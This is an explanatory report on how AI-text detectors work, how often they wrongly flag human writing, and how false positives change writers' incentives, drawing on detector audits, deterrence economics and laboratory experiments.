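# How unreliable AI detection changes the behaviour of the people it polices

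## What do AI detectors measure, and how often are they wrong?

An AI detector is software that estimates, from a finished text or picture alone, whether an AI made it. Detectors spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent prose stopped being good evidence of a human author. Universities now use them to check student essays, and editors and conference organisers use them to check manuscripts. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, ran every submission to one of its 2026 tracks through a commercial detector called Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026).

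A detector flags work that it classifies as AI-made or probably AI-made. Flagging human work is a false positive, and passing AI-made work is a false negative. After a false positive, an innocent author has to contest the verdict, while after a false negative a teacher or editor goes on assuming that the text reflects its author. False positives also have a less visible effect, because people who know they happen may change how they write, or which tools they use, before anyone has accused them of anything. How much reason they have to do so depends on how often detectors err, and published figures for that range from zero to 100%.

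### From a text to a score

Plagiarism software, which schools have used since around 2000, looks for passages that match something in a database. An AI-made essay usually matches nothing (Hao, 2026, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*), so a detector has to look for statistical traces instead. This matters to anyone accused, because a plagiarism report includes the copied source, which both sides can read, while a detector typically returns only a number. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, imagine a professor who has a verdict of "95% AI" and nothing else to present at a hearing.

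One family of detectors scores how predictable the words are. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, gives a probability to every possible next word and writes by choosing among the likely ones. A detector turns this around. It feeds the finished text to a language model and records the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity, which for a text of N words is

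perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word i, given the words before it) ).

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. AI text tends to have low perplexity because a similar model generated it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability of the words varies over the text.

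People write predictable prose too, so detectors can mistake their work for AI writing. A writer with a small English vocabulary uses common words. A famous document is predictable to a language model if it appeared many times in the training data, which probably explains why detectors in 2023 were labelling the US Constitution AI-made.

Pangram and its competitor Originality.ai instead use trained classifiers. Developers collect large numbers of human and AI texts, label each one, and adjust a neural network until it separates the two kinds. The developers don't choose which features the network uses, so nobody can say exactly why it flagged a given essay. Hao judges that such classifiers slightly outperform methods with hand-picked features on material like their training set, but can degrade sharply on new kinds of writing or new AI models. Pangram also reports using hard-negative mining,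 in which the developers look for human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and train it on those again.

A third method is to ask a chatbot. Hao calls this highly unreliable, and until recently it was. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 chat models released since July 2024. When asked whether a person or an AI wrote the prose, GPT-4o scored 55%, little better than chance, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. But the choice of chatbot matters a great deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent and cheaper model, labelled about one in seven fully human documents as AI-made.

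All three methods measure resemblance: how far a text looks like the AI writing that the developers, or the chatbot, already know. None of them observes who wrote it. (Watermark tests differ, because they look for a signal that the AI's maker planted in its output on purpose.)

### Where to draw the line

Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write both error rates as functions of that threshold. With s for the score and τ for the threshold:

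- false-positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, given that a human wrote the text)
- false-negative rate = Pr(s < τ, given that an AI wrote the text)

Raising the threshold τ only removes texts from the flagged group, which lowers the false-positive rate when those texts are human and raises the false-negative rate when they are AI-made. The size of this trade-off depends on the tool. When Jabarian and Imas raised Originality.ai's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of human passages it wrongly flagged fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, and the share of Claude Opus 4 texts it missed rose from 30% to 42%. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.71% throughout, presumably because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between them reclassifies few texts.

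An institution that worries most about false accusations can first set the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. It can then set each tool's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much AI text each tool still catches.

Detectors can rank differently on AUROC, a popular summary of accuracy, than on how many AI texts they catch at a low false positive rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. In Creo and Ranganath's comparison of 16 detectors, an open-source tool called MAGE came second on AUROC with 0.913. At a 1% false positive rate, MAGE caught 4.2% of the AI texts, while Fast-DetectGPT, with a lower AUROC of 0.861, caught 59%.

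### What a flag is worth

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-made items it flags. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are AI-made.

Suppose a department checks 1,000 essays, 300 of them AI-made, with a detector that catches 80% of AI essays. It correctly flags 240. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 7 of the 700 human-written essays, so 240 of its 247 flags are right, about 97%. If the false-positive rate is 10%, it flags 70 human-written essays, and 240 of 310 flags are right, about 77%. If the rate stays at 10% but only 50 of the 1,000 essays are AI-made, the same detector catches 40 of them and flags 95 human-written ones, so only 40 of 135 flags are right, about 30%.

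| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right, 300 AI essays in 1,000 | Share of flags that are right, 50 AI essays in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 30% |
| 1% | 97% | 81% |
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

If b is the share of submissions written with AI (the base rate), c is the share of those that a detector flags, and f is the share of honest submissions it flags (the false-positive rate), then the share of flags that are correct is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). If the threat of detection deters students from using AI, the base rate drops, and a larger share of the remaining flags falls on honest work.

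People often confuse a detector's false-positive rate with the chance that a flagged text is human. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the newsletter writer veryfineprint took Pangram's advertised false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. That would hold only at particular base rates of AI-made text. If one text in 1,000 were AI-made and the detector caught 80% of those, a scan of a million texts would yield 800 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones. One flag in nine would then be wrong, even if the advertised rate were accurate.

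Even with a low false-positive rate, false flags become likely when a detector checks many papers. Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism service, in August 2023. *DoPE* (2026) recounts the university's reasoning that a 1% rate on 75,000 papers a year would mean about 750 wrongful accusations. That figure is an upper limit, because the 1% applies only to papers that students wrote themselves. A student who submits forty honest essays over a degree, each with an independent 1% risk of a false flag, has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one. That chance rises to 98.5% if the risk per essay is 10%, and falls to 0.4% if it is 0.01%.

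### The same writers again

The one-in-three figure assumes that a false flag on one essay is independent of a false flag on the next. That assumption fails because detectors measure style, and a student's style carries over between essays. Suppose the average rate is still 1%, but a tenth of students face a 10% chance on each essay and the rest face none. The expected total of false flags is the same, but only about 10% of students ever get one, rather than 33%, and students in that tenth can expect four each. They look like repeat offenders to a disciplinary panel that treats a second flag as confirmation of the first.

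Different detectors often wrongly flag the same texts. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 AI models, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. If their errors had been independent, about 21% of human abstracts would have been flagged by at least one detector. The actual figure was 11.9%, because the errors overlapped. That is still about 12 times the error rate of a single detector, so running a text through every available checker and believing any that flags it makes a false accusation much more likely.

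The best-known evidence on which writers are wrongly flagged is now mostly of historical interest. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, fewer than three essays would be expected to be flagged by all seven at those rates.

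Liang and colleagues then tested whether perplexity explained the false positives. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate dropped from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. So the tools were reacting to plain wording, and an honest writer could make a false accusation less likely by having AI revise the essay. The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the 61% figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of a current commercial product.

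Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that better engineering cannot entirely remove the problem. The argument starts with a marker who does not know how a particular student normally writes. Some students may write in a way that is statistically close to AI output. Garland measures this closeness by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any one set of texts. A distance of 0 means that the sources are identical, and 1 means that they never overlap.

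Suppose a tenth of students write so much like AI that any detector's flag rate for essays they wrote themselves is within 5 percentage points of its flag rate for AI essays. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, so the average false-positive rate across all students is at least 7.5% (0.10 × 0.75). If the university instead required a false-positive rate below 1% for every student, it could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

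The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether real students write as much like AI as it assumes. Garland says the numbers are illustrative. The argument that they are realistic relies partly on the 2023 TOEFL figure, which can be checked against newer audits.

### Error rates since 2025

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from news to résumés, and had four AI models write counterparts. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged 0.71% of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai 0.11% and Pangram none. An open-source classifier built on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95%. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's rate rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's to 3.3%.

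Epoch AI, a research group, repeated the exercise with the detector versions available in June 2026, using 495 passages that 99 established writers wrote before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, so its error rate was about 10% for short-story writers and 1% for bloggers and scientists.

Pangram used to claim an even lower overall error rate, about 1 in 10,000, varying with the kind of writing. Its own benchmarks for Pangram 4, released in 2026, give a rate of 0.0041%, or about one error in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per*. Other researchers have tested various versions of Pangram on text that almost certainly contains no AI writing.

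| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 306 journal abstracts, 2013–15 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 passages by established writers | 0 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 5,000 journal abstracts, 2009–18 | 1 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 4 | 20,100 web pages from before 2022 | 2 |
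| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 English documents | 0 |

Versions 4 and 4.1 together wrongly flagged 2 of 29,787 texts, about one in 15,000, which is too few errors to distinguish that rate from Pangram's figure of one in 24,000. If a detector flags none of n human texts, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below roughly 3/n, so establishing Pangram's figure this way would take about 72,000 human texts without a flag. The independent tests therefore support a very low rate for the current product on ordinary English prose, but neither confirm nor contradict the exact number. A co-author of the Desai study works at Pangram, but the web-page test in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very few flags on essays from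 before ChatGPT, though the number rises if "mixed" verdicts count as flags.

These results limit how far Garland's worry applies. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-made texts in the Desai collection. If a tenth of the human authors had written within 0.05 of AI output, then by Garland's inequality the detector would have flagged at least 9% of the human documents, or nearly 900. It flagged none, so overlap on that scale does not exist for English documents averaging about 750 words. It could still exist for short answers or rigid assignments. These audits also draw heavily on published prose, so they provide only limited evidence about second-language students writing under exam conditions.

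A low false positive rate for one tool also does not carry over to another, even from the same company. Visokay and colleagues ran a smaller open model from Pangram's developers on web pages from before 2022, at a threshold chosen to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered by website, which suggests the model was reacting to page templates as much as to the writing.

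False-positive rates vary widely among free and open-source detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents, both as originally written and as revised by a native-speaking editor. The documents, mostly academic papers and application essays by non-native English writers, came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On originals from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of AI, the false-positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 17% for MAGE, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93% for a RoBERTa classifier and 100% for the crudest predictability score.

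The paired design keeps the author and content fixed while the wording changes, which a comparison of native and non-native writers cannot do. After human editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. An author who pays for proofreading may therefore become more or less suspect depending on which detector the journal uses.

Some of the extreme results come from the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's scores to a common scale and applied one cut-off of 0.5, and a better threshold would have avoided flagging many of the human texts. They also tested no AI texts, so a detector that never flags anything would look perfect. Binoculars, for example, caught 1.4% of AI text at a 1% false-positive rate in Creo and Ranganath's comparison, though a version of it caught 73% on a different benchmark used by Visokay and colleagues.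 Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors either, so their results don't show what happens to a student whose university has bought a good one.

### What the good tools miss

The best detectors now rarely flag human writing by mistake, partly by letting a lot of AI writing through. Nakajima and Mizuno found that one detector, Pangram 3.3.2, wrongly flagged just one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. They also had 23 AI models rewrite abstracts and gave Pangram 400 rewrites from each. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer open model from Meta. In Nakajima and Mizuno's simulations, a detector that had been catching over 99% of rewrites caught 3.8% when Muse-Glimmer was introduced.

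When Epoch AI asked chatbots to imitate a particular author's style using five samples, the three commercial tools missed between 10% and 18% of the resulting texts, with scientific writing the hardest to catch. For mathematical proofs, *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught only about 32% of AI-written text and labelled one human passage as AI-assisted. The catch rate matters to someone deciding whether to cheat, while someone afraid of a false accusation is concerned with the false positive rate, and either rate can change without the other.

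### When honest writers did use some AI

All of these audits treat a text as either human or AI-made. Plenty of honest writing combines the two, and the error rate for that writing depends on how much AI use the rules allow.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the newer ones and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate for the newer abstracts ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology.

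Karr and colleagues decline to call these false positives, since the authors may have used AI. That caution seems right. If the long words and formal phrasing of the humanities were the only cause, the theology abstracts from 2013 should have been flagged too. Most of the flags on recent abstracts probably reflect some use of AI, although human style may also have drifted towards that of chatbots.

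How often detectors flag a text depends on how AI was involved in writing it. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of the original abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older abstracts and 80% for the newer ones; GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When they ran the AI versions through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites text so that detectors are less likely to flag it, fewer than 4% were still flagged. This kind of rewriting goes further than a grammar check, and many teachers would object to it. But where a school permits it, a student who follows the rules is far more likely to be flagged than the audits on untouched human text imply, and more likely than a student who has AI write everything and then hides it.

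Definitions of AI-assisted text vary. Desai and colleagues note that Pangram applies the label only when the amount of AI editing passes a threshold, whereas some academic benchmarks apply it to any text that has been through a chatbot, even if only 2% of the words changed. Flagging the same essay can therefore count as a false positive under one definition and a correct detection under the other.

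### What people believe about the error rate

Students and authors react to the risk they perceive, and their perceptions seem to have formed early. Creo and Ranganath describe a "crisis of trust" in which much of the public still doubts detectors or avoids them, even though developers have fixed the error with the US Constitution. Some scholars also rely on early evidence. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, a policy paper from November 2026, calls detection unreliable on the basis of the TOEFL study and a 2023 test of 14 tools, none of which reached 80% accuracy. Those studies described the software of their time fairly, but they are not a safe guide to the leading commercial tools of 2026. In Epoch AI's June test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 4% of human passages, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, though the passages came from established writers, not language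 learners.

A writer who fears being falsely flagged may still be acting reasonably. Her teacher may be using a free tool of the kind that flagged nearly everything for Park and colleagues, or asking a weak chatbot. She usually cannot look up her own risk, so she has to guess. The interfaces that Jabarian and Imas used do not show the thresholds behind the detectors' verdicts, and vendors can change the software without notice. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing it. If she guesses that her risk is 10% when it is really 0.01%, she has as much reason to protect herself as someone whose risk is 10%.

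## In theory, how do false positives change the incentive to use AI?

Economists have modelled how the decision to obey the law changes when courts sometimes punish innocent people and let guilty ones go. Their model applies to AI detectors with little change. It gives a condition for when a writer is better off being honest, and a small extension shows when an honest writer would pay for a tool to get past the detector.

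### When honesty pays

Suppose a student could use AI on an essay where the rules forbid it. From here on, b is what she would gain by doing so, in saved time or a better mark, rather than the base rate. The detector flags AI-made work with probability p and honest work with probability f, its false-positive rate. Assume for now that every flag leads to a punishment, and let S be her loss from it.

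If she uses AI, she can expect b − pS. If she stays honest she can expect −fS, because honesty does not fully protect her. Honesty pays as long as −fS is at least b − pS, which rearranges to

b ≤ (p − f) × S.

The right-hand side is the deterrence limit, the largest gain that the threat of punishment can outweigh. Deterrence here means people refrain from an act because they expect to be punished for it.

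Suppose the penalty S is 100, the detector flags AI essays with probability p = 0.8 and honest essays with probability f = 0.05, and a student gains b = 50 from using AI. She stays honest as long as b is below the limit S(p − f), which is 75 here. Her expected loss is 5 if she is honest and 30 if she cheats. If the false-positive rate rises by ten percentage points to 0.15, the limit drops to 65. A ten-point fall in the detection rate lowers it by the same amount, so false accusations weaken deterrence exactly as much as missed cheating does.

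The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and to Gary Becker, whose 1968 article on crime and punishment started the modern literature. In 1986, Ivan Png added both kinds of court error to the model and showed that the two carry equal weight. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a dictionary entry on the economics of enforcement, applies the errors only to people the authorities have already detected. A school that scans every essay puts every student in that position, which gives the simpler condition above.

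A percentage point of false positives weakens deterrence as much as a percentage point of missed AI texts, so deterrence alone does not favour protecting the innocent. The higher threshold that Jabarian and Imas tried on Originality.ai cut false positives by 0.16 percentage points but raised missed AI texts by 12 points. With S at 100, that change lowers the deterrence limit from about 70 to 58. A school that cared only about deterrence would keep the low threshold and accept the extra false accusations. The reason to avoid them has to be something other than deterrence, such as the harm they do to the accused.

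### A tool that lowers both risks

Suppose a humanizer costs 2, cuts the cheat's risk from 0.8 to 0.3, and cuts the honest writer's from 0.05 to 0.01.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses AI and gains 50 | 50 − 80 = −30 | 50 − 30 − 2 = 18 |
| Student is honest | −5 | −1 − 2 = −3 |

The student who was better off being honest now does best by cheating and buying the tool. If she would never cheat, she is still better off buying it, because she loses 3 instead of 5. This is defensive use, which means using detectors, humanizers or other AI tools on one's own honest work to avoid a false accusation. When both kinds of student buy the tool, the deterrence limit falls from 75 to 29.

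Using the tool changes a cheat's risk from p to p′ and an honest writer's from f to f′. An honest writer buys it when (f − f′)S is more than the price, and a cheat buys it when (p − p′)S is more than the price. In the example, the honest writer would pay up to 4 and the cheat up to 50.

If the school has a better detector, with f at 0.01, and the tool cuts that to 0.002, the honest writer loses 1 without the tool and 2.2 with it, so she stops buying it. The cheat still gains 18. The fivefold cut in false positives has ended defensive use but lifted the limit only from 29 to 31, because the cheat's risk depends on p′, which has not changed. The 0.3 in the example may also overstate how well detectors work. Karr and colleagues, whose humanizer reduced the share of AI-written abstracts flagged to below 4%, conclude that detection punishes people who use AI legitimately and spares those willing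 to cheat with a humanizer.

The school could raise the penalty instead. With the better detector, a penalty of about 166 would deter the student who gains 50. Deterring a student who gains 80 would take about 270, but above 250 honest writers start buying the tool again, because the penalty is large enough to make protection against a rare false accusation worthwhile.

The example leaves out that a humanizer rewrites the text by machine, so under a strict ban an honest writer who uses one has done roughly what she feared being accused of. Milder AI help can also backfire. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish the older abstracts, Pangram's flag rate rose from zero to 64%, so for a writer who turns to a chatbot for protection, f′ can be far higher than f.

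### Writers whose own prose looks like AI

The deterrence limit varies between writers because their false-positive rates differ. With p at 0.8 and S at 100, the limit is 75 for students with a 5% false-positive rate and 50 for students with a 30% rate. If the gains from cheating are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a quarter of the first group cheats and half of the second. This can happen even if the two groups are equally honest, because following the rule protects the second group less and so fewer of them find it worthwhile. A university that looked only at its records would find more real cheating among the students it most often accuses falsely, and might take that as evidence that the detector works.

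The gap between any detector's flag rates for AI texts and for a student's own texts cannot exceed Garland's total variation distance. The deterrence limit for that student therefore cannot exceed the distance times S. Garland's hypothetical students have a distance of 0.05, so a penalty of 100 outweighs a gain of at most 5. Restoring their limit to 75 would take a penalty of 1,500. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.75, an honest essay would then carry an expected loss of 1,125. The recent audits suggest that few writers of full-length English essays are close to this position.

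### Does the risk cancel out?

The Danish law professor Henrik Lando disputed the standard result in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2006), which separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. He illustrates the difference with speeding. A faulty speed camera can fine a driver who kept to the limit. Only drivers who obey the limit risk this undeserved fine, so the error makes obeying the law less attractive. A misread licence plate can send a driver someone else's ticket whether or not he was speeding himself. If r is the chance of that, he faces an expected penalty of (p + r)S when he speeds and rS when he does not. The difference is pS, the same as it would be without the error, so deterrence is unchanged.

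Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that every conviction of the wrong person also lets a guilty one go. In their example, a criminal faces a 50% chance of a $50 fine, so a crime has to be worth more than $25 to him. If he also faces a 10% chance of being fined for someone else's crime, his chance of being fined for his own must fall, say to 40%, because some crimes are now blamed on the wrong person. A crime then has to be worth only more than $20.

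For AI detection, that dispute matters less than the distinction behind it. A false positive on an essay is like a faulty speed reading, because the school knows who handed in the essay but no offence took place. A student who cheats on that essay replaces the risk f with the risk p, so f does not cancel and the standard result holds. Co-authorship is closer to the misread plate, since an author whose colleague slips AI text into a joint paper can be accused regardless of how she wrote her own part.

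Lando also points out that a second punishment may add little to a first, and this does apply to students. Suppose a university expels anyone with a single flag, and a student writes forty essays. Her chance of keeping her place is (1 − f)⁴⁰ if she writes them all honestly and (1 − f)³⁹ × (1 − p) if she cheats on one. The limit for that essay is therefore (1 − f)³⁹ × (p − f) × S. At a 5% false-positive rate it is about 10, against 75 for an essay on its own, because she will probably be expelled even if she writes it honestly. At 0.01% it stays near 80. The calculation treats flags as independent, which overstates the effect for most students and understates it for the few whom detectors flag repeatedly.

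Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, argue that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals don't weaken deterrence equally, even when the court's mistake is about the act. In their working paper of the same title, they reason that people who obey the law seldom come before a court, so its errors seldom affect them. A conference that scans every submission removes that protection, while a teacher who scans only suspicious essays partly restores it. If she checks 60% of AI essays and 10% of honest ones, the detector in the running example catches 48% of the cheats and falsely flags 0.5% of honest students. Compared with scanning every essay, this cuts false accusations by 90% but also lowers the deterrence limit from 75 to 47.5.

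### Permitted help and the size of the penalty

So far we have assumed that the student either uses AI or doesn't, but many rules allow some help, such as polishing sentences, and forbid the rest. Lando argues that when people can adjust how far they go, the risk of a wrong verdict often makes them overcautious. A robber who fears that a court will mistake his toy gun for a real one might carry a real one instead, or he might carry no gun. Similarly, suppose polishing is allowed and worth 10 to a writer, but a detector flags 64% of polished texts and the penalty is 100. She then expects to lose 64 by doing something the rules permit. She might give up polishing, or she might decide that if she is going to run that risk anyway, she may as well have AI write the whole essay. Lando reads the earlier literature as suggesting that overcaution is more likely, unless measurement is so poor that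 behaving better hardly changes the verdict.

In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) weighs deterrence against the chilling of harmless acts when choosing how much evidence to require. Polinsky and Shavell add that people may drop out of an activity altogether. An author can do this by not entering a competition whose organisers scan every entry, but students cannot easily stop writing essays.

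In Becker's model, the best policy is heavy penalties and rare checks, because checks cost money and fines do not. False positives undermine that advice. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that audits job applicants, some of whom game its selection process. More auditing improves the firm's accuracy only until it deters the gaming. Beyond that point, extra audits only flag honest applicants by mistake, and eventually qualified people stop applying.

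A firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations picks the heaviest penalty it can and audits as little as possible. Suppose the harm to each falsely accused person grows with the square of the penalty. Halving the audits and doubling the penalty keeps deterrence constant and halves the number of people falsely accused, but each of them suffers four times as much, so total harm doubles. A planner who counts that harm therefore audits more and sets a lower penalty. When the gain from cheating rises, the planner audits more and leaves the penalty unchanged.

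### What people do in the laboratory

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested the equal-weight result with students in Milan. Each player started with 10 euros and could steal 10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves faced a 10-euro fine but kept the money. Without errors, stealing and honesty paid the same. The researchers then let half the thieves escape the fine, or fined half the honest players, or let a quarter of the thieves escape and fined a quarter of the honest players. Each change gave theft an expected advantage of 5 euros.

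| Errors | Share who stole, 48 students playing every version | Share who stole, 144 students making one choice each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | not run |
| Half of thieves escape | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Half of honest players fined | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| A quarter of each | 77.1% | not run |

Missing thieves and fining the innocent both sharply increased theft, and fining the innocent increased it more. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion. A thief who pays the fine still has the stolen money and ends with 10 euros, while an honest player who pays it ends with nothing. They checked this by changing the starting sums. When honest players started with 20 euros, and an unjust fine left them with 10, theft under false fines was only 77.8%. When players started with nothing, theft under missed thieves rose to 94.4%. With the stakes matched in this way, fining the innocent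 had no extra effect on theft.

For students, this implies that the equal-weight rule probably understates the damage from false positives, since an honest student who is wrongly failed has no gain from cheating to offset the loss. The size of the effect does not carry over to students, because the game used error rates of 25% and 50% and its players started out so close to indifferent about stealing that any error would tip them towards it.

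That experiment fixed the chance of punishment in advance, but in schools people decide whether to act on a flag. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) studied how people punish on poor evidence. Groups of four in Bonn played ten rounds. In each round, players could put up to 20 units into a common pot, and each unit returned 0.4 units to every member. The group therefore did best if everyone gave everything, but each individual did best by giving nothing. Players then saw reports of what the others had given, which were accurate more often in some versions than in others. In most versions, they could then pay one unit to take three from someone else.

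| Reports true | Punishment allowed | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chances to punish that players used | Share of possible gains achieved, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 69% |
| 90% | yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 44% |
| 50% | yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 8% |
| 50% | no | 8.8 | none | 34% |

The researchers had expected doubt to make people punish less. Instead, players punished about twice as often when half the reports were false, though more mildly each time. Low contributors gave more after being punished, but people who had given at least the average gave less. With half the reports false, groups that could punish ended up poorer than groups that could not. The fall in gains at 90% accuracy was only weakly significant.

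Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* found more restraint in a game where outsiders decided on punishment, because the outsiders responded to the quality of the evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that Grechenig's players were punishing people who had apparently cheated them. A teacher who feels deceived by a student may behave more like a group member than an outsider. Baumann and Friehe also found that potential offenders responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size, which suggests that a severe penalty is unlikely to make up for a weak detector in schools.

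### Beliefs, shame and what an accusation means

In the condition, p and f are the probabilities a student believes. If she still thinks f is 30%, her deterrence limit stays at 50 even if the detector has improved. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), which analysed Reddit posts, found students worrying about future false flags. One student described a teacher who asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay and got a yes. If a student expects that answer for every essay, p and f are both 1 for her, and the threat does not deter her.

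The economist Isaac Ehrlich suggested in 1982, however, that a wrongful conviction may strengthen deterrence if onlookers think it is correct. Similarly, students who see innocent classmates punished and assume they cheated will overestimate p.

The condition and the Milan experiment both leave out shame, since nobody in the experiment learned who had paid a fine. Rizzolli and Stanca expect publicity to deter theft when the only errors are missed thieves, because honest people can then be sure of avoiding disgrace. When the innocent are also at risk, honesty no longer guarantees that. They also suggest that people may resent being punished for following the rule more than the loss itself would explain, although their data showed no sign of it. The model can represent such resentment by giving the honest writer a larger S than the cheat, and a working appeal by giving her a smaller one. If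 false accusations hurt twice as much as deserved ones, the limit in the running example falls from 75 to 70. If nine in ten falsely accused students then clear their names with little trouble, it rises to 79.

The penalty may also shrink as errors spread. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that a criminal record carries less stigma when more of the people with one are innocent. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 use AI and the detector flags 16 of them. At a 5% false-positive rate it also flags 4 honest students, so 80% of its flags are right. At 20% it flags 16 honest students, and only half its flags are right. Let the formal penalty be 60, and let disgrace add up to 40 in proportion to the share of flags that are right. The total penalty then falls from 92 to 80, and the deterrence limit from 69 to 48. If the penalty had stayed at 92,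 the limit would have fallen only to 55. In Mungan's model, even the mistakes of identity that Lando thought harmless weaken deterrence in this way, because stigma depends on the share of convicted people who are guilty, whatever kind of error convicted the rest.

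## Does the threat of detection reduce AI use?

Deterrence depends on what students believe about a detector, so teachers who warn a class are trying to change those beliefs. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), an analysis of instructors' forum posts, describes a professor who put the syllabus as hidden text in a Word document that looked blank. The professor opened the document in front of students, had ChatGPT produce a full-page summary of the syllabus from it, and then explained that AI tools can leave traces in many ways.

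There is little evidence on whether warning people about AI detection reduces AI use. The most direct experiment was very small and involved no penalty. Larger studies of copying and exam cheating, most from before ChatGPT, suggest that a warning alone does little and that people cheat less when they expect consequences.

### Warning people who write with AI

In *Can Humans Detect AI*, Tabach (2026) recruited 21 writers through friends, classmates and social media. Each wrote two opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words on remote work, one for and one against, with a chatbot on the same screen. Twelve saw a yellow notice saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their text and that the study would record the score. The other nine saw no notice.

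The warning barely changed how much chatbot text people handed in. Tabach scored each piece from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched any single chatbot reply, with 1 meaning an exact copy. The median was 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. Warned writers took longer over each piece (a median of 668 seconds against 560) and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. A few of them abandoned it and wrote unaided, so Tabach concludes that the warning polarised people. But a handful of people account for that whole pattern. Only six of the 41 texts scored near zero, and for one of those the software had failed to record the chatbot's reply.

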